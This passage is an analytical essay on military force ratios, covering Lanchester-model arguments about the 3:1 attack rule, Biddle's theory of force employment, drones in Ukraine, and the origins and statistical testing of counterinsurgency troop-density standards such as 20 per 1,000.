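According to The Dupuy Institute, German attackers with roughly even numbers lost slightly fewer soldiers than the defenders did, while American attackers with somewhat better odds lost nearly four soldiers for every German lost. One explanation is that the German troops were better, and another is that they attacked under easier conditions. If many of their attacks were counterattacks against troops who had not yet dug in, V rather than the CEV should account for part of the gap.

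Measuring troop quality without looking at battles is a better answer to the charge of circularity. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long found that democracies tend to do well in war mainly because of superior human capital (roughly, the population's education and skills), good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and a Western cultural background. Researchers can observe these traits in peacetime, but the traits describe whole countries, and a general needs to know the quality of the division he faces.

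### A threefold or a ninefold edge

In Dupuy's formula, quality multiplies strength, so defenders outnumbered 3:1 must be three times as effective as the attackers to cancel the disadvantage. In Lanchester's models, they must also be three times as effective if soldiers fight one-on-one, but nine times as effective if each side can concentrate its aimed fire.

Suppose A attackers face D defenders. In a given time each attacker disables k enemies and each defender disables qk, so q measures the defenders' advantage in quality. First assume that the battle consists of duels, with N soldiers on each side fighting at any moment and the rest waiting their turn.

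- Attackers fall at the rate qkN, and defenders at the rate kN.
- Dividing one by the other gives dA/dD = q, so A − qD stays constant.
- Both sides run out together when A = qD. At 3:1, q = 3.

Now suppose that everyone can fire at any enemy, as in the square law.

- Attackers fall at the rate qkD, and defenders at the rate kA.
- Dividing gives dA/dD = qD/A, so A² − qD² stays constant.
- Both sides run out together when A² = qD². At 3:1, q = 9.

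Under the square law, greater numbers help in two ways. With three times as many soldiers, the attackers fire three times as many shots, and each attacker receives a third as much of the defenders' fire. In one-on-one combat, by contrast, two of every three attackers can do nothing until the first has fallen.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a red force with twice the numbers of a green force whose units are three times as effective. Green would win if the units fought in duels, but under the square law red wins, because 2² is greater than 3, and it still has half its force when the last green unit falls. MacKay concludes that an army whose strength is in numbers should bring all its units into the fight as fast as it can. It follows that the army with more effective units should avoid an open fight against the whole enemy force at once.

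A threefold advantage in troop quality, the most that Lawrence credits to the German units at Kharkov and Kursk, offsets a 3:1 disadvantage in numbers if quality multiplies strength. Under the square law, it offsets only about 1.7:1, the square root of three. Neither rule fits the records of past battles well, so the two answers are best read as the ends of a range. Where a battle falls in that range depends on how many attackers can fight at once.

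### Adding chance

Lanchester's equations leave out chance, so whichever side has the advantage at the start is certain to win. Kress and Talmor (1999) examined the 3:1 rule with Markov models that treat each casualty as a matter of chance. In these models, the odds of the next casualty depend only on how many soldiers each side has left.

Under the square law, a lone defender facing A attackers hits one of them before being hit with probability q/(A + q), where q is his effectiveness relative to each attacker. If he is three times as effective, this probability is 3/6 against three attackers, 3/5 against two and 3/4 against one. He therefore beats all three with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the attackers win about 78 per cent of the time. If the attackers give up as soon as they lose one man, they win only half the time, because they must hit the defender first.

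| Defender's edge in quality | Attackers' chance if they fight to the last | Attackers' chance if they give up after one loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 75% |
| Threefold | 78% | 50% |
| Ninefold | 45% | 25% |

Only one case in the table gives attackers the even chance that the Army's staff college claimed for 3:1. In that case, the defender is three times as good and the attackers will not accept more than one casualty. The attackers' willingness to take losses matters about as much as the defender's quality, and a force ratio includes neither.

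Kress and Talmor modelled several basic combat situations and found that 3:1 was a reasonable requirement for the attacker in some, more than necessary in some and too low in others. They cautioned that their results came from an abstract model of the battlefield.

Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, reached a similar conclusion with mathematics from statistical physics. They modeled the two armies as a pair of particles that wear each other down while subject to random disturbances, which are larger in larger battles. In their calculations, whether 3:1 is enough depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and tolerance for losses, which they note agrees with the earlier probabilistic work. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both models start from Lanchester's square law. They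 show when the rule would hold if combat followed that law, an assumption that would have to be tested against battle records.

### One tank at a time

In the 1982 Lebanon war, an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks advanced in single file along a mountain road toward the village of Ein-A-Tinna, where about six Syrian tanks were waiting. The Syrians hit the first Israeli tank when it came around a horseshoe bend, then the second as it took over the lead, then the third, and the battalion commander withdrew. The Israelis outnumbered the Syrians about 5 to 1 overall, but at the bend their single file put one tank at a time against about six.

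*Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) uses this fight to introduce three handicaps that Lanchester left out. An attacker may be unable to bring his whole force to bear, the kind of limit on massing that Mearsheimer relied on in the case of Germany. He may waste fire on positions he has already knocked out because he cannot tell live targets from dead ones. He may also withdraw long before he has lost his whole force.

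Suppose 300 attackers face 100 equally good defenders who fight to the end. The ground has room for only 100 attackers at a time, and they can't see which trenches are still occupied. Both sides start with 100 people firing. As defenders fall, their fire weakens. The attackers keep 100 in action, but a growing share of their shots goes into empty trenches, so their effective fire weakens at the same rate. The two sides therefore lose people one for one, and when the last defender falls the attackers have lost 100, a third of their force. If a third is the most they will accept, they need at least 3:1.

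Under the square law, the attackers lose only 17 if all 300 are in action and can see every target. If the defenders give up after losing half their number, the handicapped attackers lose 50. A force of 150 can sustain that loss, so the required ratio drops from 3:1 to 1.5:1 with no change in weapons or skill.

In general, when the defenders fight to the end, the attacker needs about

qD² ÷ (C × L)

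soldiers, where D is the number of defenders, q their edge in quality, C the number of attackers who can fight at once and L the share of his force he is willing to lose. The formula follows from the equations of Atkinson and colleagues and holds as long as he gives up before his remaining force falls below C. In the example it gives 100² ÷ (100 × ⅓) = 300. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such handicaps give the 3:1 rule a natural theoretical basis. The formula also shows why no one number could serve everywhere. Halving the room to fight doubles the number of attackers needed, and so does halving the losses they will accept.

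They conclude that an army able to deploy less than half its force against aimed fire gains more from getting more of its existing units into action than from an equal increase in reserves or weapon effectiveness. At Ein-A-Tinna, for example, a second road would have helped the Israelis more than another thirty tanks behind the bend.

### Biddle on how armies use their forces

In the introduction to *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that by 1914 firepower had become so lethal that moving large bodies of troops in the open was suicidal. By 1918 armies had learned to survive it with a set of methods he calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups under their own leaders while other weapons suppress the enemy. Infantry, tanks and artillery support one another. Commanders defend in depth with reserves behind, and thin out quiet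 sectors to concentrate troops for an attack elsewhere.

Biddle argues that superior numbers "can be decisive or almost irrelevant" depending on how both sides fight, because an army that exposes itself to fire is destroyed before its numbers can have any effect. Many armies never master the methods that limit exposure, because these demand long training and junior officers whom the state trusts to act alone. He also writes that the standard measures of national strength predict the results of wars no better than a coin flip.

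Dupuy had similarly noticed that weapons had become far more lethal over the centuries, but casualty rates had fallen or stayed level because armies dispersed. Tank losses in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war resembled those of intense battles in the Second World War.

Biddle tested his argument on battles that should have been hard for it to explain, according to course notes on *Military Power* written for a US Air Force strategy school. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British on the Somme in Operation Michael with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers. Defence usually prevailed at that time, yet they broke through a shallow British line. According to The Dupuy Institute, they advanced up to 40 miles and captured more than 75,000 soldiers before British and French reserves arrived by rail and stopped them. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood with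 a large superiority in tanks, aircraft and men. Their armour advanced on a narrow, exposed front against a deep German defence with strong reserves, and the attack failed.

The third case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them in the fighting, fewer than one in 3,000 (Biddle 1996, *Victory Misunderstood*). Most published forecasts of its losses had been more than ten times too high. In the best-documented engagement, at a map line called 73 Easting, an American cavalry troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles attacked through a sandstorm and hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Counting vehicles, the attackers' force ratio was about 0.3:1.

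Biddle concludes that the one-sided outcome of the 1991 Gulf War took both superior technology and a gap in skill. The Iraqis made mistakes in concealing and protecting their positions, and the new American weapons made those mistakes far deadlier than older weapons would have. The US Marines' record suggests that technology alone was not enough. Their tanks were of 1960s design and lacked the Army's thermal sights and modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. There is also evidence against the popular explanation that the Iraqis had no will to fight. At 73 Easting, Iraqi troops kept firing as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, and they counterattacked after dark.

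He could test this because researchers had reconstructed 73 Easting minute by minute in a computer simulation. According to the course notes, the simulated Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles when the Iraqis fought as they really had, and 48.3 when the Iraqis fought by modern-system standards with the same equipment. Correcting only one of the Iraqi errors did not save the Iraqis. This is the clearest of his tests, because only the tactics changed, but the 48.3 figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about how well troops can hide and how often gunners hit.

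Biddle also ran statistical tests on data about wars, battles and weapons. No data set records how armies used their forces, so he had to rely on indirect signs such as the nationality of the troops. By his count, the evidence contradicted most of the predictions he drew from theories based on numbers or technology and supported most of those from his own theory. These tests carry less weight than his case studies, since nationality also reflects wealth, education and much else.

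Biddle's factors have one advantage over Dupuy's CEV, which has to be inferred from the result of a battle. A scout can see beforehand whether a defence is deep, whether the tanks are camouflaged and how much of the force is in reserve. But these factors don't fully explain outcomes either. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (2015) applied Biddle's formal model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008, found that the outcome did not match it, and pointed to morale and unit cohesion.

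Numbers still matter when armies fight in similar ways. In *Butcher's Bills*, Hickman (2023) analysed two sets of engagements (945 and 823) from the wars of 1792 to 1815, including sieges, raids and skirmishes. Larger forces suffered more casualties but were more likely to win. The 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 showed almost no link between numbers and victory. One likely reason is that Hickman's armies came from a single period and had similar muskets and cannon. Hickman also included Napoleon's presence, which Wellington had reckoned was worth another 40,000 troops, as a separate factor.

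### Ukraine since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two countries' large armies have used drones on a greater scale than in any earlier war. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) described the change as evolutionary. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies at Columbia University, where he teaches, he argued that the tools, though often new, mostly produced familiar results because both armies had adapted in ways that sharply reduced their effect. *The Big Three Revisited*, a study of tanks, drones and manoeuvre in the war, also places the war closer to those of the twentieth century than to futuristic ideas of combat.

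Drones, constant surveillance and minefields each make it harder to turn a local superiority in numbers into a successful attack, and both sides have put many more drones over the front since Biddle wrote. Drones that watch day and night can spot an attacking force while it assembles, which takes away surprise, the only thing that gave the attackers greater combat power in the invented battle above. Mines confine vehicles to a few cleared lanes, so fewer attackers can fight at once. Armed drones can strike the troops and trucks waiting behind.

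The formula for a crowded attack gives a rough idea of how this changes the ratio. As before, 100 defenders of equal quality fight to the end, and the attackers stop after losing a third of their force.

| Attackers who can fight at once | Attackers needed if they cannot tell live targets from dead | Attackers needed if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 (3:1) | 150 (1.5:1) |
| 50 | 600 (6:1) | 300 (3:1) |
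| 25 | 1,200 (12:1) | 600 (6:1) |

The right-hand column shows that surveillance also helps the attacker, who needs half as many troops if his own drones show him which trenches still hold defenders. In this calculation, constant observation on both sides can offset halving the space but not cutting it to a quarter. The table probably understates the difficulty, because it assumes that troops waiting their turn are safe, while in Ukraine drones can hit them. Nobody has measured these quantities for the real front, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism, not any actual battle there.

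Attackers have often responded by sending a few soldiers forward at a time, on foot or on light vehicles. Small groups give drones fewer targets and need less cleared ground. But the attacker loses much of the benefit of massing, because a commander with a 3:1 advantage in a sector who attacks this way fights each defender at closer to even odds. His superior numbers then take effect slowly, by letting him replace losses for longer than the defender can.

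Ratios reported for parts of this front, such as 3:1 or 6:1, are estimates, because neither army publishes unit strengths that outsiders can check. They often come from officials with a reason to make the odds look bad or good. A government asking for weapons and a general explaining a retreat both benefit from appearing heavily outnumbered. The figure may also refer to soldiers, shells fired per day or drones, and these ratios can favor different sides, since an army short of infantry may have the better drones.

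In a forecast of ground warfare in 2050, Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, quoted by The Dupuy Institute, wrote that trenches would become less effective once munitions could manoeuvre into them. Pilots in Ukraine already fly small explosive drones into trenches and dugouts.

According to the course notes on *Military Power*, a weapon that could reliably find and destroy any target on any terrain would overturn Biddle's argument. Drones are a step toward such a weapon, but infantry in Ukraine still hold ground from cellars, woods and dugouts, and attackers still have to send soldiers to take it.

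## Where the counterinsurgency ratios came from

Armies in a conventional battle can usually find each other, but an insurgent's main protection is that soldiers cannot tell him from a civilian. Outnumbering him 50 to 1 doesn't help a patrol that can't find him. A government therefore needs troops mainly to find insurgents and to keep them away from the people who feed, hide and inform them. Peter Krause explains in the MIT Center for International Studies' *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (2007) that what soldiers see and hear themselves is still the best source of intelligence in these campaigns, even though intercepts and aerial images have improved.

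Protecting people takes even more troops. Suppose a district has 300 villages of 1,000 people each, and 60 insurgents can attack any of them at night before help arrives. If a guard post can hold out against three times its number, each village needs 20 guards and the district needs 6,000. NATO faced the same problem on its long front, but here each village is a sector, so there are 300 to defend. The district needs 100 guards per insurgent (the tie-down ratio) and 20 per 1,000 residents (the troop density).

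If a second band of 60 appears and the two attack separately, 6,000 guards are still enough, although the tie-down ratio falls to 50:1. If the two bands join forces, every village needs 40 guards unless a government reserve can arrive in time. If the number of villages doubles, the government needs 12,000 guards against the original 60 insurgents. The number of guards needed depends on how many places need protection and how many insurgents can gather for one attack, and much less on the total number of insurgents.

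### Ten soldiers for every guerrilla

The older rule is based on the number of insurgents, and nobody knows who first proposed it. The historian Shawn Woodford writes in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* that belief in such ratios seems to have taken hold during the Malayan Emergency of 1948 to 1960, when Britain fought a communist rebellion in its colony.

Two veterans of the Malayan campaign rejected the rule. Richard Clutterbuck wrote in 1966 that "much nonsense is heard on the subject of tie-down ratios". His example was the claim that it takes 10 to 12 government troops to tie down one guerrilla, which he called a dangerous illusion. Sir Robert Thompson, a British staff officer in the campaign who later influenced American thinking on Vietnam, said a journalist had invented the rule.

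Woodford took Thompson's remark from a 2013 article by Riley Moore, and the wording was garbled along the way. The Dupuy Institute's version of the rule is 20 troops per 1,000 insurgents, while Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) gives 10, 12 or 20 per 1,000. Taken literally, either version implies that a platoon could defeat 1,000 guerrillas. Thompson probably meant 10, 12 or 20 soldiers per insurgent, though he may have meant a density per 1,000 inhabitants. His remark is therefore poor evidence about the journalist, but it does count against the idea that the British learned the ratio from their success in Malaya.

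Like the 3:1 rule, the tie-down ratio has been used for different claims. Clutterbuck was attacking a claim about how many soldiers it takes to keep one guerrilla busy. By 2006 the US Army was describing an assumption that soldiers needed a 10:1 or 15:1 advantage to win. A government could keep every guerrilla busy for years without defeating the rebellion, so evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

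In the monograph *Boots on the Ground* (2009), US Army major Kozelka calls the tie-down ratio misleading because insurgents are so hard to count. A government that applies a ratio of 10 troops per insurgent but counts only half the insurgents will send half the troops the rule requires.

### Quinlivan's six operations

James Quinlivan, who directed RAND's research centre for the US Army, based his ratios on the number of inhabitants instead. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) examines how large a force the United States would need to restore order in a failing state. It covers counterinsurgency and any other operation in which soldiers, paramilitary forces and police restore and maintain order. Quinlivan argued that the size of the population and how much protection or control it needs determine the size of the force, as long as the opposition has not begun to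 fight with regular units.

For comparison, he noted that the United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people. He then described six operations.

| Operation | Forces he counted | Inhabitants | Density per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Zone of Germany, after 1945 | US Constabulary | 450 per constable | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, UN mission | 16,000 troops and 3,600 police | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
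| Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 Indian troops, paramilitaries and police | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 US soldiers and Marines | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 troops, police and special constables | 5.5 million | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 British troops and local police | 1.6 million | About 20 |

The Constabulary in Germany kept public order and fought the black market in a country that had surrendered, and Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate for those limited aims. The UN mission in Cambodia supervised a ceasefire and an election but had no presence outside the large towns and no real means of coercing the armed factions. In Punjab, Indian forces fought Sikh militants who had some popular support. Human rights organisations accused the Indian forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and Quinlivan remarked that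 even such a harsh campaign had needed a large force.

In the Dominican Republic, American troops separated the two sides of a civil war that was just beginning and took responsibility for keeping order in much of the country, especially the capital. In Malaya, the British combined about 40,000 soldiers with 71,000 police and special constables. In Northern Ireland, Britain kept up its force for more than 25 years.

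Woodford reports that Quinlivan examined 13 cases but does not list them. Quinlivan wrote that he would describe each of his historical examples, and he described six. Adding peacetime police and Mogadishu, which he mentions in passing, still leaves the total well short of 13.

The article does not set a minimum of 20 per 1,000 either. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces in them had not always won. He called generating forces "necessary but not sufficient" for a stability operation to succeed, but the article doesn't say how many troops are enough.

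Krause points out that only Malaya and Northern Ireland were successes at 20 per 1,000. Germany, Punjab and the Dominican Republic became stable at densities below 10, while the French in Algeria had more than 20 and failed. He also criticizes Quinlivan for counting police inconsistently.

That inconsistency greatly affects the comparison between Malaya and Cambodia. Quinlivan's figure for Malaya includes the police, most of them local. Counting only soldiers would lower it to about 7 per 1,000, while adding the 210,000 members of the Home Guard to his figure, though not all of them were armed or active, would raise it to 58. His figure for Cambodia leaves out about 60,000 Cambodian police whom the UN supervised. Counting them would raise the density from 2.2 to nearly 9. By Quinlivan's count, Malaya had nine times Cambodia's density, but if local police are counted in both places or in neither,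 it had only two or three times the density.

Governments sent more security forces where they faced armed resistance than where they were policing a defeated country, so the densities in the table also do not show what would have happened in Malaya with half the force.

Quinlivan was more interested in population growth. The Dominican Republic had 7.6 million people by about 1993, so matching the troop density of 1965 would have required 50,000 troops instead of 24,000. Some planners hoped to need fewer troops by securing one area at a time, starting with the capital, but Bogotá alone had 5 million inhabitants and would take 100,000 troops at 20 per 1,000. He expected that capitals, which had once stayed calm while the rest of the country was in disorder, would now often be the centre of it.

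### Keeping one soldier deployed

A country that sends 100,000 troops abroad needs a much larger army, because soldiers have to come home, rest and retrain before they can go again. If a tour lasts T and soldiers spend R at home between tours, a steady rotation keeps T ÷ (T + R) of the force away. The army therefore needs (T + R) ÷ T soldiers for each one deployed.

| Months deployed | Months at home | Soldiers needed per soldier deployed | Army needed to keep 100,000 deployed |
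|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 24 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 300,000 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 15 | 12 | 1.8 | 180,000 |

The first three rows use Quinlivan's figures from 1995, when Western governments generally limited tours to six months. The other two show how an army can deploy more of its soldiers but wears them out faster. Quinlivan expected short gaps between tours to hurt training and drive experienced soldiers out of the service. For example, a tank brigade cannot train as a brigade while its infantry battalion is abroad.

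An army of 500,000 that keeps a fifth of its soldiers deployed can secure 5 million people at 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, if the local government contributes nobody. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every soldier can do the job, and Quinlivan thought the infantry would have to do most of it. He calculated that securing a city of one million at a density above 10 per 1,000 could take 17 of the regular US Army's 68 infantry battalions. With six-month tours, every infantry soldier would have served there within two years.

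Local forces change this calculation more than anything else because they do not rotate. If an army needs five soldiers for each one it keeps deployed, 100,000 local police officers do the work of an army of 500,000, provided they are as effective as the foreign soldiers they replace. Local police and constables made up well over half of the full-time force in Malaya, so Britain's burden was much smaller than the density of 20 suggests.

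### From a range to a standard

In summer 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues warned in *RAND Review* (2003) that the United States had sent fewer troops than had historically been needed to stabilise war-torn countries. Patrick Belton reproduced much of Quinlivan's essay in a blog post, *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (Belton, 2003). Quinlivan now wrote that successful strategies for securing and controlling a population had required at least 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, about ten times as many as a peaceful population needs.

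This claim was stronger than his 1995 one. Quinlivan's earlier cases included operations that had restored order with fewer than 10 per 1,000. His new evidence was that NATO had entered Bosnia in 1995 with more than 20 per 1,000, and that the force in Kosovo in 2000 was also somewhat above 20.

In Bosnia and Kosovo, NATO troops were keeping the peace after a war, not fighting an established insurgency. The troop density in Bosnia also depends on how many people are assumed to have fled. Kozelka calculates 21.8 troops per 1,000 people from a population of 2.75 million, which implies about 60,000 troops. John McGrath, an Army historian, used a population of 4 million, which lowers the density to 15 for the same number of troops.

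RAND's *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) compared American efforts to rebuild countries from Germany onward. James Dobbins, a former ambassador, wrote in *RAND Review* that the larger the force relative to the population, the fewer casualties it suffered and inflicted, and that most of the operations with large forces for the population had suffered none. Large forces may well deter violence, but a defeated or exhausted country is also likely to be quieter under occupation, whatever the size of the force, and a handful of cases is too few to separate the two explanations.

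An article circulated by CASI, a group concerned with sanctions on Iraq, used RAND's figures to calculate that matching the troop density in Kosovo would take about 376,000 more soldiers than the United States had in Iraq.

### The dispute over Iraq

The argument about troop numbers began before the invasion of Iraq. On 25 February 2003 Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops the operation would need, and Shinseki answered "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, called the estimate "far off the mark". His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, said it was hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilise Iraq than to conquer it. He expected Iraqis to greet the Americans as liberators.

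Kozelka reports several of the figures that officials had discussed. The last column below divides each by Iraq's 25 million people.

| Proposal | Troops | Density per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld's preference | 125,000 or fewer | 5 |
| Planners at Central Command, which ran the war | 275,000 | 11 |
| Central Command's plan of 1998 | 385,000 | 15 |
| Quinlivan's standard | 500,000 | 20 |

Shinseki gave no ratio, and his "several hundred thousand" could fit the last three rows. According to The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006), opponents of the war had reason to stress troop numbers because the numbers drew attention to its cost, at a time when 73 per cent of Americans supported military action. Critics later treated Shinseki's rough answer as the number of troops the government should have sent.

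Planners disagreed more about how many troops the occupation needed than about how long they would have to stay. A Central Command plan briefed to Rumsfeld in 2002 called for 270,000 troops at the start of the occupation but only 5,000 after 18 months. Quinlivan's examples suggested a much longer commitment. In Bosnia, troop density took five years to fall below 10 per 1,000 inhabitants.

Quinlivan calculated that keeping 500,000 foreign troops in Iraq on a "24-month rotation cycle" would need a base of 2.5 million troops, which he considered clearly infeasible. The factor of five fits a six-month tour followed by 24 months at home. If the whole cycle lasted 24 months, the factor would be four and the base 2 million, still far more than any likely coalition could supply. He concluded that the Iraqis needed their own security forces quickly. By then Paul Bremer, the American administrator,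 had disbanded the Iraqi army.

Even the much smaller force in Iraq strained the US Army. In September 2003 the Army conceded that up to 45,000 soldiers might have to serve back-to-back deployments, according to Government Executive's *Army troops, budget stretched to the limit* (2003). It was the first such warning since conscription ended in 1973. The same week, the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the U.S. Military's Ability to Sustain an Occupation* (2003) examined how large a force the Army could keep in Iraq by rotating its units. By 2009, RAND reports, the Army had 183,000 troops on operations. It had lengthened tours to 15 months and then sent some soldiers back after less time at home than they had spent abroad.

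About a third of an army of more than 500,000 was deployed in 2009, so the formula would allow two months at home for every month away. Soldiers who deployed actually got much less time at home, partly because many others were in training, in schools or in jobs that kept them at home. A planner who divides the whole army by five will overestimate how many troops it can keep abroad.

In 2006 General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, told Congress that Shinseki had been right that more troops were needed immediately after the invasion. Others, including Congressman John Murtha, argued that a large American presence looked like an occupation and drove Iraqis to the insurgency. Their argument is a serious objection to any rule that counts foreign soldiers and local police equally. If each additional foreign battalion also creates insurgents, a higher density may bring less security than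 the rule predicts, and the best way to increase density may be to recruit local forces.

People on either side of the debate could also choose their density by choosing which forces to count. In December 2005 the coalition had 183,000 troops in Iraq. Adding the 54,000 Iraqis analysts considered operational gives Kozelka's figure of 9.3 per 1,000, while adding all 223,700 Iraqis on the rolls gives about 16. Early in 2007, Krause calculated 6.3 for coalition troops alone, 11.3 with the Iraqi army and 18.4 with the police as well. American combat troops numbered about 60,000, or roughly 2 per 1,000. The additional 20,000 troops President Bush was sending would raise the highest count to 19.1, just short of the standard.

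### McGrath's average and the field manual

Officers had few other standards to compare these figures with. McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, examined seven operations that most people would consider successful, including the American war in the Philippines of 1899 to 1901, the occupations of Germany and Japan, Malaya, Bosnia and Kosovo. They averaged about 13 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The same ratio in Iraq would mean about 325,000 troops, which is also "several hundred thousand".

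McGrath's average of 13 per 1,000 combines ratios from just under 5 in Japan to 21 in Kosovo, and a planner gains little from a figure halfway between two such different occupations. McGrath studied only successful operations. If failed ones had also used 13 per 1,000, a planner could not use that ratio to judge his chances. In the foreword, Colonel Timothy Reese warned readers about averages with the joke about a six-foot statistician who drowned in a river that averaged five feet deep. He also wrote that the standard of 20 per 1,000 rested on "some questionable assumptions".

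The density standard entered official doctrine in December 2006, when the US Army and Marine Corps published the field manual *Counterinsurgency* (FM 3-24). General David Petraeus, who soon took command in Iraq, had overseen the work. In paragraph 1-67, the manual rejects the old 10:1 and 15:1 assumptions on the ground that no fixed ratio of troops to insurgents ensures success. It recommends density as a better gauge and reports that most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents of the area of operations. Twenty is "often considered the minimum", but the manual warns that any such calculation depends on the situation.

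The manual thus applied the number to the area of operations, although the original figure of 20 came from national densities in Malaya and Northern Ireland. Within the area of operations, Kneece and colleagues found peak densities of 28 in Malaya and 54 in Northern Ireland. A planner using the manual's method would need considerably more than 20 to match those two campaigns.

Officials and journalists paid more attention to the number than to the warning. Kneece and colleagues found that 20 per 1,000 had become a rule of thumb outside the armed forces too, including in the debate over sending more troops to Afghanistan. Kozelka concluded from Malaya and Iraq that a force was more likely to reach a "tipping point" as it approached 20 per 1,000. His two cases cannot establish a threshold because he chose both as successes and had no failures to compare them with.

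Krause was more generous to Quinlivan. He argued that a politician who must decide this month may find a rough answer now more useful than a reliable one in two years, and that 20 per 1,000 had been a decent ballpark figure. This is a reasonable defence of a planning factor, but it works less well for a number that people had begun to cite as the minimum for success.

The figure soon dropped out of doctrine. The armed services' joint counterinsurgency manual of October 2009 kept troop density as a measure but left out the figure of 20. It also advised commanders who could not get enough troops to consider limited aims or a longer campaign. Woodford found no troop densities, tie-down ratios or other force requirements in the 2013 edition of the joint manual or the 2014 edition of FM 3-24. He thinks statistical studies of past insurgencies probably led to the change, although the studies disagreed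 and Kneece and colleagues had endorsed 20 as a minimum.

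## Whether more troops win counterinsurgencies

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led the American and British governments to pay for a large collection of data on past insurgencies, including troop numbers, which Quinlivan had lacked. Seven sizeable studies followed between 2004 and 2011, and Shawn Woodford compares them in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*. Larger forces generally went with better results for the government, but the researchers disagreed about how much they helped and whether to compare troop numbers with the number of insurgents or the number of inhabitants.

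| Study | Cases | What they measured | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Dupuy Institute | 83 | Tie-down ratio | Government victory | Nearly always above 10:1 |
| Hossack, British Ministry of Defence | 34 | Tie-down ratio | Military success | 47% at 10:1, 77% at 100:1 |
| Libicki, RAND | 89 | Tie-down ratio | Insurgents do not win | Weak benefit from a higher ratio |
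| Blaho and Kaiser, Center for Army Analysis | 74 | Both measures | Victory; stalemates left out | Tie-down ratio matters, density does not |
| Goode, Center for Army Analysis | 42 | Density | Rising violence reversed | At least 2.8 per 1,000, more as violence rises |
| Kneece and colleagues, Institute for Defense Analyses | 41 | Density in the area of operations | No military defeat | 50% at 16 per 1,000, 75% at 40 |
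| Friedman, Harvard | 171 | Several, including density in the area of operations | Outcome of the war | No threshold; under 15 points gained from 5 to 80 per 1,000 |

The seven studies are weaker evidence than seven independent studies would be. The Dupuy Institute compiled the data behind four of them (Lawrence's, the two from the Center for Army Analysis, and the one by Kneece and colleagues), so an error in its files could affect all four.

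### Soldiers per insurgent

Christopher Lawrence's team collected data on 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and analysed 83 of them. Governments nearly always won when they had more than 10 soldiers per insurgent and usually lost when they had two or fewer.

The effect of the force ratio depended on the rebellion's cause. Where the rebels had only a limited political or ideological basis, the ratio made little difference as long as the government had the larger force. Against broadly popular rebellions, governments lost every war at 5:1 or less, won half at ratios between 6:1 and 10:1, and won three quarters at 10:1 or more. A government with 100,000 soldiers facing 20,000 popular insurgents was therefore at a ratio where governments had always lost, and needed another 100,000 soldiers to reach one where they usually won. These three groups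 are too broad to show whether the odds of winning jump at 10:1 or rise steadily towards it.

Andrew Hossack, who worked for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, found a much weaker effect in campaigns since the First World War. He compared the two sides' median annual strengths. The chance of success was 47 per cent at a ratio of 10:1 and 77 per cent at 100:1. Woodford describes this as 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, but the pattern cannot continue to 1,000:1, where the chance would be 107 per cent.

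A logistic curve drawn through Hossack's two figures, plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, avoids that problem. It gives an even chance of success at about 12:1, 57 per cent at 20:1 and 69 per cent at 50:1. Kneece and colleagues report Hossack's result as a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) when the ratio quadruples. The curve multiplies the odds by 2.2, so the two versions agree fairly well. On this curve, a government with 100,000 soldiers against 10,000 insurgents would have to double its army to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

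Martin Libicki of RAND also found that insurgents won less often when the government had a higher ratio, but he called the relationship "not particularly strong". He did not test whether it could be due to chance.

Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser of the Center for Army Analysis tested 34 possible influences on the outcomes of 74 wars and found statistically significant correlations for 11. The government's highest annual tie-down ratio was among the 11, but troop density was not, so they dropped troop density. According to Kneece and colleagues, the Center's analysts accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive on each test, so about three of the 34 would have passed even if none mattered. Because 11 passed, the correlations probably aren't all due to chance, but some may be.

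Woodford also counted Lawrence among those who had found no link between density and outcome. Lawrence corrected him in The Dupuy Institute's *Category Force Ratios*, explaining that in 2004 he had made a table from 28 cases and judged from a quick look that density had little value for prediction. He had not tested this rigorously, so his result is weak evidence against a link.

### Soldiers per inhabitant

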